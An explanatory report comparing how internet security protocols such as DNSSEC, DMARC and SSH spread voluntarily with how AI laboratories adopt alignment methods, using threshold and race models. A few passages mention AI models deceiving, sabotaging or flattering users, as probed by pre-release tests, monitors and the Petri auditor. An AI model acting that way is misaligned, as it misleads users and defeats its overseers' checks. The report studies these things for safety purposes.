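# What Makes Competitors Adopt Safety Techniques Voluntarily: Lessons from Security Protocols for AI Laboratories

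## What voluntary adoption means, and the protocols compared

Voluntary adoption means taking up a technique that no law requires. Most of the internet's security technology has depended on voluntary adoption to spread, and some of it has failed to. A group of engineers publishes a standard, and then many thousands of separate organisations, many of them competitors, each decide whether to adopt it.

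The results vary enormously. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025), in *HTTPS by default*, put the share of pages that Google's Chrome browser loaded over HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, at roughly 30–45% in 2015 and 95–99% around 2020. Signed domain names have had far longer. According to ICANN's *DNSSEC*, an explainer from the organisation that coordinates the world's domain names, engineers began work in the 1990s on what became DNSSEC, a system of digital signatures that exposes forged answers when a computer looks up a name such as example.org. In 2025 only about 7% of domains had working signatures, by the figures in APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026). (APNIC is the registry that allocates internet addresses in Asia and the Pacific.)

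Both techniques protect people from attackers who tamper with what they see online, and no general law required either one across the internet. They differ in what they cost, how many parties have to act, and whether any firm could push others to adopt them. These differences now matter to the companies that build the most capable AI models, which face a similar choice about safety techniques.

### Three stages of adoption

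A single adoption percentage can mislead badly. Nearly all the common software for looking up domain names has been able to check DNSSEC signatures for years, so counting capable software would make DNSSEC look like a success.

*What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008) offers a better measure. Written for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the internet's technical standards, it lists three signs that a protocol has failed: no mainstream hardware or software implements it, nobody deploys it (capable devices go unsold, or their owners leave the feature off), or nothing anyone does relies on it. The opposites of these signs give three stages of adoption: makers build the technique into products, operators switch it on, and somebody uses it.

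Every new protocol starts without implementations, deployment or use, so Thaler and Aboba suggest waiting five to ten years before judging it. They see the lack of any of these as a symptom, and think the cause usually lies in who bears the costs and who gets the benefits.

Using a security technique has to include enforcing it, because a check protects nobody if messages or connections that fail it still go through.

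Email has the clearest example. DMARC is a short public record in which the owner of a domain name tells other people's mail servers what to do with messages that carry the name but fail authentication. The owner can ask them to reject the message, quarantine it (in practice, mark it as spam), or take no particular action, a policy called "none". Support for DMARC was built in long ago, and the largest mailbox providers now require bulk senders to have a record. Berezin, who scans public mail records daily, reports in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* that 458,467 of the million most popular domains had DMARC records in July 2026. Only 46.9% of those, around 215,000 domains or a little over a fifth of the list, requested quarantine or rejection for all failing mail. The most common record, identical at 58,064 domains, has a policy of "none" and no address for reports.

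A policy of none does have a proper purpose. The current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), defines a "monitoring mode" in which the owner requests no action but collects reports from receiving servers. The owner can use the reports to find which legitimate messages would fail, and fix them before asking anyone to reject mail. Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026), in *From Matrix to Metrics*, recommend starting this way, but owners tend to stay there. Of the 100,000 popular domains that they tracked from April to December 2025, 19,625 began with reports switched on and no protection for recipients. By the end, 2,225 of these, or about one in nine, had moved to a policy that enforced and kept the reports. Another 8,508 domains had neither protection nor reports, so their owners were not monitoring anything.

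The share of DMARC records that offer no protection depends on the definition. Länge and colleagues classed 51.2% of valid records as giving recipients no protection in April 2025. They included records that exempted subdomains, since an attacker can invent a subdomain. Palisade's *State of DMARC 2026* (2026), a scan by an email-security vendor, covered a similar set of domains in August 2026. It found that 36.0% of those using DMARC had a main policy of none, which asks recipients to take no action against mail that fails the check. Some of the gap may be real improvement over the sixteen months between the two studies.

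### Degrees of voluntariness

The word "voluntary" also covers a range of cases. At one end, the choice is entirely the firm's. A company that runs its own lookup servers can turn on DNSSEC checking by changing a few lines in a configuration file, and in most places nobody will penalise it for not doing so.

Often, though, a company the firm deals with requires adoption. Google and Yahoo announced in 2023 that anyone sending 5,000 or more messages a day to their users would have to publish a DMARC record, and Microsoft joined them in May 2025. Mail from senders who do not comply may go to spam or bounce, as Länge and colleagues describe. BetaNews' *Less than eight percent of top domains implement the toughest DMARC protection* credits these mandates, along with the payment-card industry's security standard PCI DSS, with a rush of new DMARC records. A sender can refuse, but it would lose access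 to a large share of the world's inboxes, so adoption is hardly "voluntary" in the ordinary sense. Still, the decision is commercial, and the firm that sets the requirement can tighten or drop it without legislation. The requirement also determines how strict an adopter's policy must be, and Google and Yahoo accept a policy of "none" to begin with.

Firms can also adopt a technique voluntarily when they expect regulation. In February 2012 the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, called on internet providers to take up DNSSEC and secure routing. According to news headlines that ICANN collected at the time, providers had agreed to measures on both within two months. It is hard to say how much the prospect of a binding rule influenced them, because firms seldom put in writing that they acted to head off a law. Evidence for this kind of motive therefore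 tends to rest on timing.

Legal duty goes further, as when a government mandates particular cryptographic algorithms. From here on, "voluntary adoption" means that a firm adopts a technique by its own choice, because a partner requires it, or because it expects regulation. The term excludes legal duty, which this report discusses only for comparison.

### What each protocol does, and who must act

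**HTTPS and certificates.** When a browser loads a page over plain HTTP, anyone between the user and the site, for instance on the same wifi network, can read or alter the traffic. HTTPS encrypts the traffic. To show that the browser has not connected to an impostor, the site also presents a certificate, a digital document in which a certification authority vouches that the holder controls the domain name. Authorities sometimes issue certificates wrongly. Google (2016) pointed to one for google.com itself, which anyone could look up in a public log of certificates. For HTTPS to work, the site's operator must obtain and install a certificate, an authority must issue it, and the browser must check it, but the user does not have to do anything. Post-quantum encryption replaces part of the mathematics in this exchange with problems that a future quantum computer should not be able to solve, and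 it needs new software in both the browser and the server.

**The domain name system and DNSSEC.** The domain name system (DNS) translates names into the numerical addresses computers use to reach one another. A phone sends its query to a resolver, a server usually run by the user's internet provider or a public service, and the resolver fetches the answer from the servers responsible for the name. Under the original 1980s design, resolvers could not reliably tell real answers from forged ones. Resolvers also store answers for reuse, so a single successful forgery can send many of a bank's customers to a copy of its website, where they type in their passwords. With DNSSEC, the owner of a domain signs its data with a secret key, and the resolver checks the signature with the matching public key. The level above authenticates that public key (.org for icann.org, the root of the system for .org),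 which creates a chain of trust from the root down.

DNSSEC protects a lookup only when several parties have acted. The domain's owner, or the company that hosts its DNS, must sign the domain. The owner must then get the key details to the level above, usually by hand through the registrar that sold the name, and every level up to the root must also be signed. Separately, the operator of the resolver must turn on checking. CircleID, a trade site for the internet infrastructure industry, warns against confusing signing with checking. The often-quoted 36% figure for DNSSEC in 2025 is the share of users' lookups that pass through a checking resolver, and it largely reflects which resolver an internet provider uses. The 7% figure measures what domain owners have done.

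**Internet routing and RPKI.** The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to their neighbours which blocks of addresses they can deliver traffic to. BGP on its own cannot check whether an announcement is true. A network that announces someone else's addresses, through a typing error or on purpose, can draw in traffic meant for those addresses. The resource public key infrastructure (RPKI) lets the holder of an address block sign a statement, called a route origin authorisation, that lists which networks may announce it. Other networks compare incoming announcements with these statements and classify each announcement as valid, invalid or not found.

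The White House Office of the National Cyber Director's *Roadmap to Enhancing Internet Routing Security* (2024) lists this pairing of statements and checks as current best practice. According to TechTarget's summary, it recommends that all network operators publish authorisations and that service providers also filter, both for themselves and for smaller client networks. As with DMARC, checking achieves nothing unless operators act on the results. The RPKI documentation's *Using RPKI Data* says operators should ultimately drop invalid announcements but keep accepting "not found" ones for the foreseeable future, because so many address holders have yet to publish authorisations.

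**Email authentication.** The basic email protocol lets a sender write any address in the "From" line. Three techniques together address this. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, but receivers check that list against a hidden technical address, not the one readers see. With DKIM, the sending server signs each message, but a missing signature proves little because the receiver cannot know whether the real owner signs its mail. DMARC closes both gaps. It requires the domain in the visible "From" line to match the one that passed SPF or DKIM, and it lets the owner state what receivers should do with mail that fails. It does not stop mail from lookalike domains, such as a bank's name with one letter changed. The owner must publish the records and make sure that every service sending on its behalf, from payroll to newsletters, passes the checks. The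 policy works only if the receiving provider acts on it, and Herr and Levine say explicitly that providers have no obligation to.

In all of these cases, one party publishes something and another checks it, but the number of checkers varies widely. A few browser makers do the checking for nearly the whole web. Email has also become concentrated. According to Berezin, Google and Microsoft together receive the mail of 38.6% of the popular domains that accept mail. DNSSEC and RPKI depend on a much more scattered group of network operators, few of whom have any leverage over the rest.

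### Frontier laboratories and alignment methods

A frontier laboratory is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that develops AI models at or near the highest current capability. An alignment method is a technique for making an AI system act as its developers and users intend, or for checking that it does. Some methods are used during training, such as rewarding a model for answers that human raters prefer. Others check the model's behaviour, such as pre-release tests designed to provoke deception, or software that monitors a model in use and flags suspicious actions for a person to review.

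People who design alignment methods, much like people who design internet standards, cannot make others use their work. They may work at a university, a non-profit or one of several laboratories, but none of these positions gives them authority over the other laboratories. Their method makes a difference only if the laboratories with the most capable models use it, and each laboratory that does so gives up money, speed, capability or time, a sacrifice known as the alignment tax. Laws may require a laboratory to assess risks or publish a safety policy, but they largely leave the choice of specific methods to the laboratory.

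Security rollouts are the closest thing to a long, well-measured record of voluntary adoption decisions. Some have run for decades, and because the records are public, one person can scan a million domains every night. Frontier AI laboratories have been making these decisions for only a few years, and outsiders cannot inspect their training processes in the same way.

The stages of adoption apply to AI laboratories with little change. A method is built in when working code exists that fits a laboratory's own systems. It is on when the laboratory runs it on the models it releases, and it has force when the result can change a decision, such as by delaying a launch. A laboratory that tests for deception, finds it and still releases the model on schedule is in roughly the same position as a domain owner with a DMARC policy of "none".

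Other parts of the comparison fit less well. A laboratory can apply many alignment methods alone, which removes much of the coordination that DNSSEC and RPKI require. There are also only a handful of frontier laboratories, so a single refusal matters far more than it would among millions of domain owners. The benefit may be harder to demonstrate, too. A mail provider can count the forged messages it blocked last week, but some alignment methods guard against failures that have so far appeared mainly in experiments, and managers may reasonably question whether those methods are worth paying for.

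## When adoption pays: the threshold model

Security techniques often become more valuable to each user as more organisations adopt them, which is called a network effect. Signing outgoing email, for instance, achieves little if no receiver checks the signatures. Network effects favour techniques that are already widespread, because the first users of a new one pay the full cost and may get almost nothing for it.

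Ozment and Schechter (2006) built a simple economic model of this problem in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*. They had DNSSEC mainly in mind, but the model applies to any security technique with a network effect.

### The model and a worked example

Each user has a cost of adopting, c, and a benefit that depends on who else has adopted. The benefit may rise as others adopt, but it never falls. Users can see who has adopted, can adopt instantly and lose nothing by waiting, so each one adopts once the benefit exceeds c.

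Under these rules, a technique can spread only if users can join in some order where each gains more than it loses by adopting, counting only those who joined earlier. If nobody gains from going first, no such order exists and nobody adopts, even when a whole group would be better off if all its members did. Ozment and Schechter call this the bootstrapping problem.

For their graphs they assume that all users benefit equally and that only the share of adopters matters, not who the adopters are. If x is that share, and M is the benefit to each user once everyone has adopted, the benefit is

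B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), where Q = e^M − 1.

This choice of Q makes the benefit zero when nobody has adopted and M when everybody has. Ozment and Schechter take the logarithm from Odlyzko and Tilly's work on the value of networks. It makes returns diminish, so going from 10% to 20% adoption adds more benefit than going from 80% to 90%.

The adoption threshold is the share of adopters above which the next adopter's benefit exceeds its cost. Setting B(x) equal to c and solving for x gives

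x = (e^c − 1) / (e^M − 1).

Suppose M is 3 and adopting costs 2. If everyone adopted, each user would have a net gain of 1. But a lone adopter bears the cost of 2 and gets roughly nothing, so nobody starts. The threshold is 6.39 / 19.09, or about 33% of users. If something brings adoption above that level, everyone else has a reason to follow. At a cost of 1, the threshold is about 9%, so halving the cost cuts the required share by nearly three-quarters.

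A side benefit can lower the adoption threshold as much as a cost cut. Suppose the technique still costs 2 but gives anyone who installs it a convenience worth 1, regardless of what others do. A user now adopts when B(x) + 1 exceeds 2, or equivalently when B(x) exceeds 1, so the threshold is again 9%. People promoting a technique can therefore reduce its cost or make it useful for something else, whichever is easier.

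The percentages are only illustrative, because Ozment and Schechter did not fit their curve to data and the thresholds depend heavily on its shape. If the benefit grew in proportion to the number of adopters, as in the older rule of thumb called Metcalfe's law, the same costs would give thresholds of about 67% and 33%.

Real users also differ in how many others must adopt before they do. Suppose that, of ten firms, one will adopt alone, one waits for a single other firm, one waits for two, and so on up to nine. All ten end up adopting, one after another. But if the second firm waits for two others instead of one, the first firm adopts and nobody follows. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026), a review, describes this sensitivity as a general property of the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model, in which small changes in how thresholds vary across a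 population can make the difference between full adoption and none. A technique stuck at a low adoption rate may therefore be close to spreading widely or far from it, and you can't tell which from the rate alone.

Who goes first can matter as well. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (Almirall, Willmott and Cortés, 2026) simulates firms that copy their successful neighbours. Under some of the simulation's settings, but not others, a small minority of receptive firms was enough to spread a superior technology to the whole population, if news of their success could travel through the network. The paper presents this as a possible explanation rather than a forecast.

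### The extra obstacle for authentication

Techniques that prove who sent a message are harder to get adopted than the basic model suggests. In Ozment and Schechter's example, Bob has adopted email authentication and receives an unsigned message with Alice listed as the sender. The message is a forgery if Alice signs all her mail, but it may well be genuine if she has never adopted signing, and Bob usually cannot tell which is the case. If he accepts unsigned mail, forgers can simply leave off the signature and he has gained very little, but if he rejects it, he loses contact with every honest person who has not adopted.

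The cost of rejecting unsigned mail is very high at first and falls as more senders sign. Ozment and Schechter draw this as a falling cost curve but give no numbers. For example, if M is again 3, the basic cost is 1, and cutting off non-adopters adds a cost that starts at 2 and falls steadily to zero at full adoption, the threshold rises from 9% to about 41%.

Bob's problem goes away if he has a trustworthy way to look up whether Alice has adopted. A DMARC record with a policy of "reject" is an attempt to provide this for email, but a policy of "none" leaves Bob with nearly the same problem.

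Hu, Peng and Wang (2017), in *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols*, applied a modified version of the model to email and asked administrators about it. They wrote to the operators of 4,000 popular domains and got only nine participants, so the results are suggestive at best. Of the eight mail services they could measure, seven checked incoming mail with SPF, DKIM and DMARC, but only three published both SPF and DMARC records of their own. One administrator said that publishing records mostly protects other providers' customers, so he cared about other people doing it. Another thought that too few had adopted so far and said "it's not worth for me to set it up".

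Some domains send no email, but attackers can still forge mail from them. Hu and colleagues argue that publishing a record for such a domain only slightly improves the owner's reputation, and that this benefit stays about the same however many others adopt. If the benefit is too small to justify publishing a record, there is no level of adoption at which it becomes worthwhile, so waiting for more adopters won't help. Two of the administrators also pointed out that nobody penalised domains for having no records. Google and Yahoo later introduced such a penalty in their rules for bulk senders.

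### Six ways past the threshold

Ozment and Schechter describe six remedies, each of which either raises the benefit curve, lowers the cost line or moves enough users at once.

The most drastic measure is a **global mandate**, which penalises anyone who does not adopt. In the example with a cost of 2, the penalty has to exceed 2 to make the first user adopt. A mandate also covers users who would lose out even at full adoption, because their costs are unusually high or their benefits low. The winners could in principle compensate them, but the gains are spread thinly over so many people that such payments are hard to arrange. Whoever imposes the mandate therefore has to fund these users or put up with their resistance.

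A **partial mandate** compels only enough users to reach the threshold and leaves the rest to follow. Private companies can impose one, as well as governments. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, and merchants and banks complied. The rest of the web didn't follow. By 2006 fewer than 300,000 certificates were in use, while .com alone had 40 million names. The mandate covered the sites with the most to protect, but these were far too few to make adoption worthwhile for everyone else.

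With **bundling**, promoters attach the technique to something that early adopters already want. This works badly when the other half of the bundle is also slow to gain adopters. Standards writers made support for IPsec, a system for encrypting internet traffic, compulsory in IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing protocol, but many IPv6 devices came without it. *IPv6 Node Requirements* (Jankiewicz, 2011) downgraded the requirement to a recommendation because other security techniques suited some devices better.

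**Adoption inside one organisation** can be worthwhile before other organisations adopt, if most of the benefit is internal. Companies first bought fax machines to connect their own offices, and once enough of them had done so, it made sense to fax other companies too.

Separate organisations can also **coordinate** and adopt a technique together, though someone then has to recruit the partners, draft an agreement and perhaps enforce it. *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017) describes an example involving competitors. Switching on IPv6 risked breaking the connection for a fraction of users, and a company that did it alone might lose those customers to a rival. The Internet Society, a non-profit, got competing companies to switch in the same period, and Thaler credits it with most of the success of this World IPv6 Launch. An earlier trial, World IPv6 Day,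 included a plan to switch IPv6 off again at the end of the day, but some participants found no problems and left it on.

The last remedy is a **subsidy**, such as a tax break for adopters or free software that lowers everyone's costs. A subsidy can also reduce the share of users that a partial mandate has to cover. In the worked example, a subsidy of 1 lowers that share from 33% to 9%.

The model can show whether a remedy makes adoption more attractive, but without measurements of costs and benefits nobody can tell in advance whether the remedy will be enough. Ozment and Schechter expected that bundling, subsidised software and a mandate for US government agencies would together be enough to spread DNSSEC among those who would benefit, although they were unsure how fast. Twenty years later, few domains have working signatures.

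### Why SSH spread and IPsec did not

SSH, or secure shell, lets a person log in to a distant computer over an encrypted connection. The older program, telnet, sent passwords in readable form. Tatu Ylönen wrote SSH after an attacker captured passwords on his university's network, and he released it in July 1995. *How and Why More Secure Technologies Succeed in Legacy Markets* (Rosasco and Larochelle, 2003) reports that SSH had around 20,000 users by the end of that year and an estimated two million by the end of 2000. It spread without help from Microsoft, which kept shipping telnet with Windows.

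SSH avoided a bootstrapping problem, even though the program on the user's machine is useless unless the distant server runs SSH too. Most people had accounts on only a few machines, and many on just one, so it made no difference to them how many servers elsewhere had SSH. An administrator could install it across an organisation, tell the staff, and get nearly the full benefit straight away. In terms of the model, the share that mattered was the share within the organisation, and one person could raise it from zero to 100%.

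The administrator also had good reason to adopt SSH. A single stolen password could let an attacker take over a whole shared machine, and the administrator would have to clean up afterwards. The commands looked almost the same as the old ones, so users had little to relearn. SSH also let programs running on a remote machine appear automatically on the user's own screen, which had previously required manual set-up every session. This convenience corresponds to the side benefit in the worked example.

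Security experts disliked how SSH handled the authentication obstacle. The first time a user connects to a server, the program accepts the server's key on trust and remembers it for later visits. An attacker who intercepts that first connection can defeat this. But people mostly return to the same few servers, and the approach spared organisations from building a system to distribute keys. SSH remains widely used. *Empirical Study of Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption Status in SSH Infrastructure* (Haque, Vinberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed data on 1.52 million hosts and found that 45.2% already supported post-quantum encryption.

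Rosasco and Larochelle compare SSH with secure file transfer, which had barely displaced the unencrypted protocol FTP by 2003. A stolen FTP password often hurt only the user it belonged to. The secure versions were slower, offered no attractive new feature, and came in several incompatible varieties. The comparison is useful, but it cannot show which difference mattered most because it covers only one success and one failure, and they differ in so many ways.

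IPsec had a much more ambitious goal, which was to encrypt and authenticate any traffic between two computers, whatever program produced it. In *Securing the Internet against Wiretapping*, Gilmore (1999) set out a plan that relied openly on a threshold. His project, FreeS/WAN, aimed to protect 5% of internet traffic, then 20% the next year and 80% the year after, through what he called the "fax effect". An organisation would put a cheap Linux computer between its network and the internet. This computer would encrypt traffic whenever the other end had one too, and otherwise send it unencrypted as before.

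The original target date for the 5% was 1996, and Gilmore was still aiming for that share three years later. When the project closed, FreeS/WAN told its users that this automatic encryption had not caught on. People wanted virtual private networks (VPNs), which connect a company's staff and offices securely to each other, and FreeS/WAN did well at that. But a company's VPN software typically came with keys for only one server, so it was no use for communicating with anyone else. A fax machine bought for internal use, by contrast, could call any other fax machine.

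There were also technical problems. *Opportunistic Encryption using IPsec* (Linux Security Summit slides, 2016) lists some, including a requirement that both ends authenticate themselves and a dependence on secure DNS to distribute the keys. Engineers did not sign the DNS root until 2010. Early adopters of FreeS/WAN were therefore waiting both for others to adopt it and for secure DNS, which had its own bootstrapping problem.

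### Who pays and who gains

Thaler and Aboba reached similar conclusions from case studies instead of a model. They list seven factors that help a protocol succeed at first: benefits that exceed costs, incremental deployability, freely available code, freedom from legal restrictions on use, an open specification, an open process for maintaining it, and good technical design. They found the first two most important. Incremental deployability means that early adopters gain something even if nobody else has adopted yet. It is easily mistaken for compatibility. Gilmore's boxes were compatible with the existing internet, but the first one installed had nobody to encrypt with.

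Thaler and Aboba count equipment, retraining, interference with network management tools, and changes to how a company earns money among the burdens of adoption. A technique with large overall benefits can still fail if these burdens fall on the wrong party. They write that success comes most easily when the people who have to deploy something also gain the most from it.

Multicast, a way of sending one video stream to many viewers without duplicating it for each, is their clearest failure on this count. Applications got most of the benefit, but every router between the sender and the viewers had to support it, and those routers belonged to service providers, some of whom charged by the amount of data sent. Application makers instead built less efficient versions that they could deploy themselves. Network address translation, which lets a whole household share one internet address, was loosely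 specified and broke some applications, but anyone short of addresses could install it without anyone else's permission, and it spread widely.

Technical quality mattered surprisingly little to a protocol's initial success. WEP, an early and badly flawed form of wifi encryption, spread because it was easy to deploy and had no competition. Open code often mattered more. A US research agency paid for a free implementation of IPv4, the internet's basic protocol, and many people credit that open code for IPv4's victory over IPX, which was arguably better designed.

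Thaler and Aboba chose their eight case studies to illustrate their points, so their conclusions are informed judgements rather than test results. IPv4 is one exception, since it could not be deployed incrementally, but the network was still small enough for everyone to switch at once.

Thaler's follow-up specifies that benefits should exceed costs for each organisation that has to act. If they do so only after many others have adopted, organisations have an incentive to wait. One way to address this is to reward early adopters more than late ones, as Bitcoin did.

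AI laboratories can apply many alignment methods alone, so who benefits from a method may matter more than the adoption threshold. An administrator could also install SSH alone, but he was protecting his own machines. If an alignment method mainly protects the public, the laboratory bears the cost and others get most of the benefit, however many laboratories adopt it.

### What the model leaves out

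Ozment and Schechter keep each user's cost fixed, though they note that costs may fall as others adopt. Expertise spreads and software improves, so a technique that seems too costly today may become worth adopting later. Treating all adopters as equal is a bigger simplification. One large mailbox provider that starts checking signatures raises the value of signing far more than thousands of small ones would.

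They also assume that users react instantly to what others have already done. In an earlier model by the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner, firms decide based on what they expect others to do. If similar firms all know each other's situation, they always move to the better standard, even when an older one is well established. They stay with the worse standard only because of incomplete information. A credible announcement could then start adoption, whereas in Ozment and Schechter's model only actual adoption influences other users. Expectations probably matter a good deal among frontier laboratories, since there are only a handful and they watch each other closely.

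According to Ozment and Schechter, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis accept that network effects are everywhere but see little evidence that they cause markets to fail, because property rights, private deals or government can often deal with them. Their argument seems more plausible for a few large firms than for millions of domain owners.

A more basic difficulty is that others' adoption can reduce the incentive to adopt. Lelarge's *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) models an infection spreading between computers. If security software protects its owner completely, its value is the risk the owner would otherwise face. That risk falls as other people install the software, so each new adopter makes the next one less willing to pay for it. People free-ride, and there is no threshold beyond which adoption sustains itself.

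A threshold can appear when protection is weak. In one of Lelarge's examples, an infected neighbour passes the infection to an unprotected computer half the time and to a protected one a tenth of the time, and computers have ten neighbours on average. When few others have the software, infections keep arriving and installing it helps little. Installing it becomes more worthwhile as more people do so, up to a point, after which free-riding sets in again. Improving a security technology can therefore reduce its adoption, as *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks* (2008) also reports. Improving alignment methods could likewise reduce their adoption if one laboratory's caution lowers the risk of an accident that would harm the whole industry.

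Finally, the users in Ozment and Schechter's model do not compete with each other, so none of them can lose customers to a rival that saves money by not adopting, or gain an advantage by adopting first.

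## What competition adds and takes away

Rivalry can change whether a safety technique is worth adopting. A firm that spends three months on extra testing may lose customers to a competitor that skipped it. The competitor also gets some of the benefit of that testing, because a serious accident at one AI laboratory would probably damage trust in all of them.

### A two-firm example

Suppose two firms are deciding whether to adopt a technique. Each adoption prevents harm worth 5 to each firm, so a firm gains 5 if it adopts and another 5 if its rival does.

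If the cost is 6, a firm that adopts makes itself 1 worse off whatever its rival does, so neither adopts, even though each would gain 4 if both did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is 4, a firm that adopts makes itself 1 better off whatever its rival does, so both adopt.

The table shows what one firm gains in each case. The last two rows add competition for customers.

| | Neither adopts | Only this firm adopts | Only its rival adopts | Both adopt |
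|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost 6 | 0 | −1 | 5 | 4 |
| Cost 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Cost 4, and a lone adopter loses sales worth 2 to its rival | 0 | −1 | 7 | 6 |
| Cost 6, and a lone adopter wins sales worth 2 from its rival | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

In the third row, a lone adopter loses sales, perhaps because its product comes out later. This loss stops both firms from adopting a technique they would otherwise adopt. The lost sales go to the other firm, so if both adopt, neither loses any. Each firm may therefore want a rule that binds both, even though it won't adopt first. In the fourth row, customers prefer the safer product, and both firms adopt despite the cost of 6.

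Within each row, a firm gains or loses the same amount by adopting whether or not its rival has adopted, so there is no adoption threshold.

The table covers only the two firms. Suppose each adoption also prevents harm worth 20 to the public, and costs the adopting firm 12. Adoption would be well worth it for society, but the firms would not agree to it even if the agreement were binding, because each would pay 12 to gain 10.

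### Models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

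If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level. Suppose one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ / (en).

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With µ and e both at 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity removes the risk entirely for two teams and cuts it to 60% for five. A higher µ also lowers the risk, because skill then matters more than risk-taking and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

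Information increases the risk in this model. With µ and enmity both at 1, two teams face a risk of about 67% if they know their own capabilities or everyone's, compared with 50% if they know no one's. More teams can also lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, only weak teams cut corners, and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. With µ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2.1% to 0.5%.

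In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed and less to safety.

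Above a critical market size, the firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support regulation for selfish reasons, because common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety (third row of the table). *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which firms deploy as fast as possible at an expected loss. It suggests making firms liable for unsafe deployment, or sharing the prize so that they have less reason to be first.

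The models differ on how much one cautious firm can achieve. In the Chicago model, according to UChicago Harris, a firm that credibly commits to going slower leads its rivals to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds a weaker response. It models three laboratories from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months if the laboratories race and 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power goes to capability research. If one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls by much less than under the common rule.

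Gan also tries to separate the effect of the prize from the effect of much of the danger falling on others. If full-speed development carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, removing the prize first closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. At a 25% risk, it closes 69%. The prize looks less important if the shared danger is dealt with first. Averaged over the two orders, removing the prize closes 65% of the gap in the first case and 44% in the second. I would not rely much on these figures.

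The 75% figure comes from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would use half their computing power for capability research.

In the same model, extra safety work helps much less than a slower pace. Requiring every laboratory to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, lowers the risk from 75% to 53.6%, while the common rule on pace lowers it to 4.1%. This difference depends partly on Gan's assumption that half of ordinary safety learning comes with time and needs no dedicated computing power. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan expects it not to slow the race because it sets no limit on speed.

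Restraint also depends on what rivals can observe. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms race when risk is low and hold back when it is high, but hidden capabilities make holding back harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases danger, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot react to each other. When firms can react, seeing that a rival has kept its word gives a firm more reason to keep its own.

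There is little experimental evidence on this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a simple race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. The researchers' preregistered predictions failed: players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. In exploratory analysis, players chose the unsafe option more often after their rival had done so. They also tended to choose it more when they were behind, but this result was statistically fragile. The setback affected only the player who took the risk, so the experiment tested rivalry without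 shared danger.

### When rivalry rewards safety

Anthropic has popularised a more hopeful idea, the "race to the top", in which a leading laboratory shows that safety can be a selling point, so its competitors have to match it.

Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that competition to release new models has also pushed laboratories to build better alignment tools. One example is Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through realistic conversations and tries to draw out deception, sabotage or flattery, while a second model scores the results. Misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025 even as models became more capable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI made progress, but xAI did not. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, says these auditors gave researchers their first alignment metric to improve against.

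The scores are good evidence that competing laboratories improved, but weaker evidence that competition caused the improvement. Rinehart does not show that customers chose models for their Petri scores, and the laboratories might have done the same work with fewer rivals.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) offers a clearer mechanism, in which several companies build competing products on one provider's AI model. If a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers. A company that prevents such accidents lowers its costs and takes sales from its rivals, so each company invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Tsoy's formulas imply that, among five companies with moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), a cut in accident costs is worth about 2.3 times as much to the company that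 makes it as to the industry as a whole, because much of that company's gain comes at its rivals' expense.

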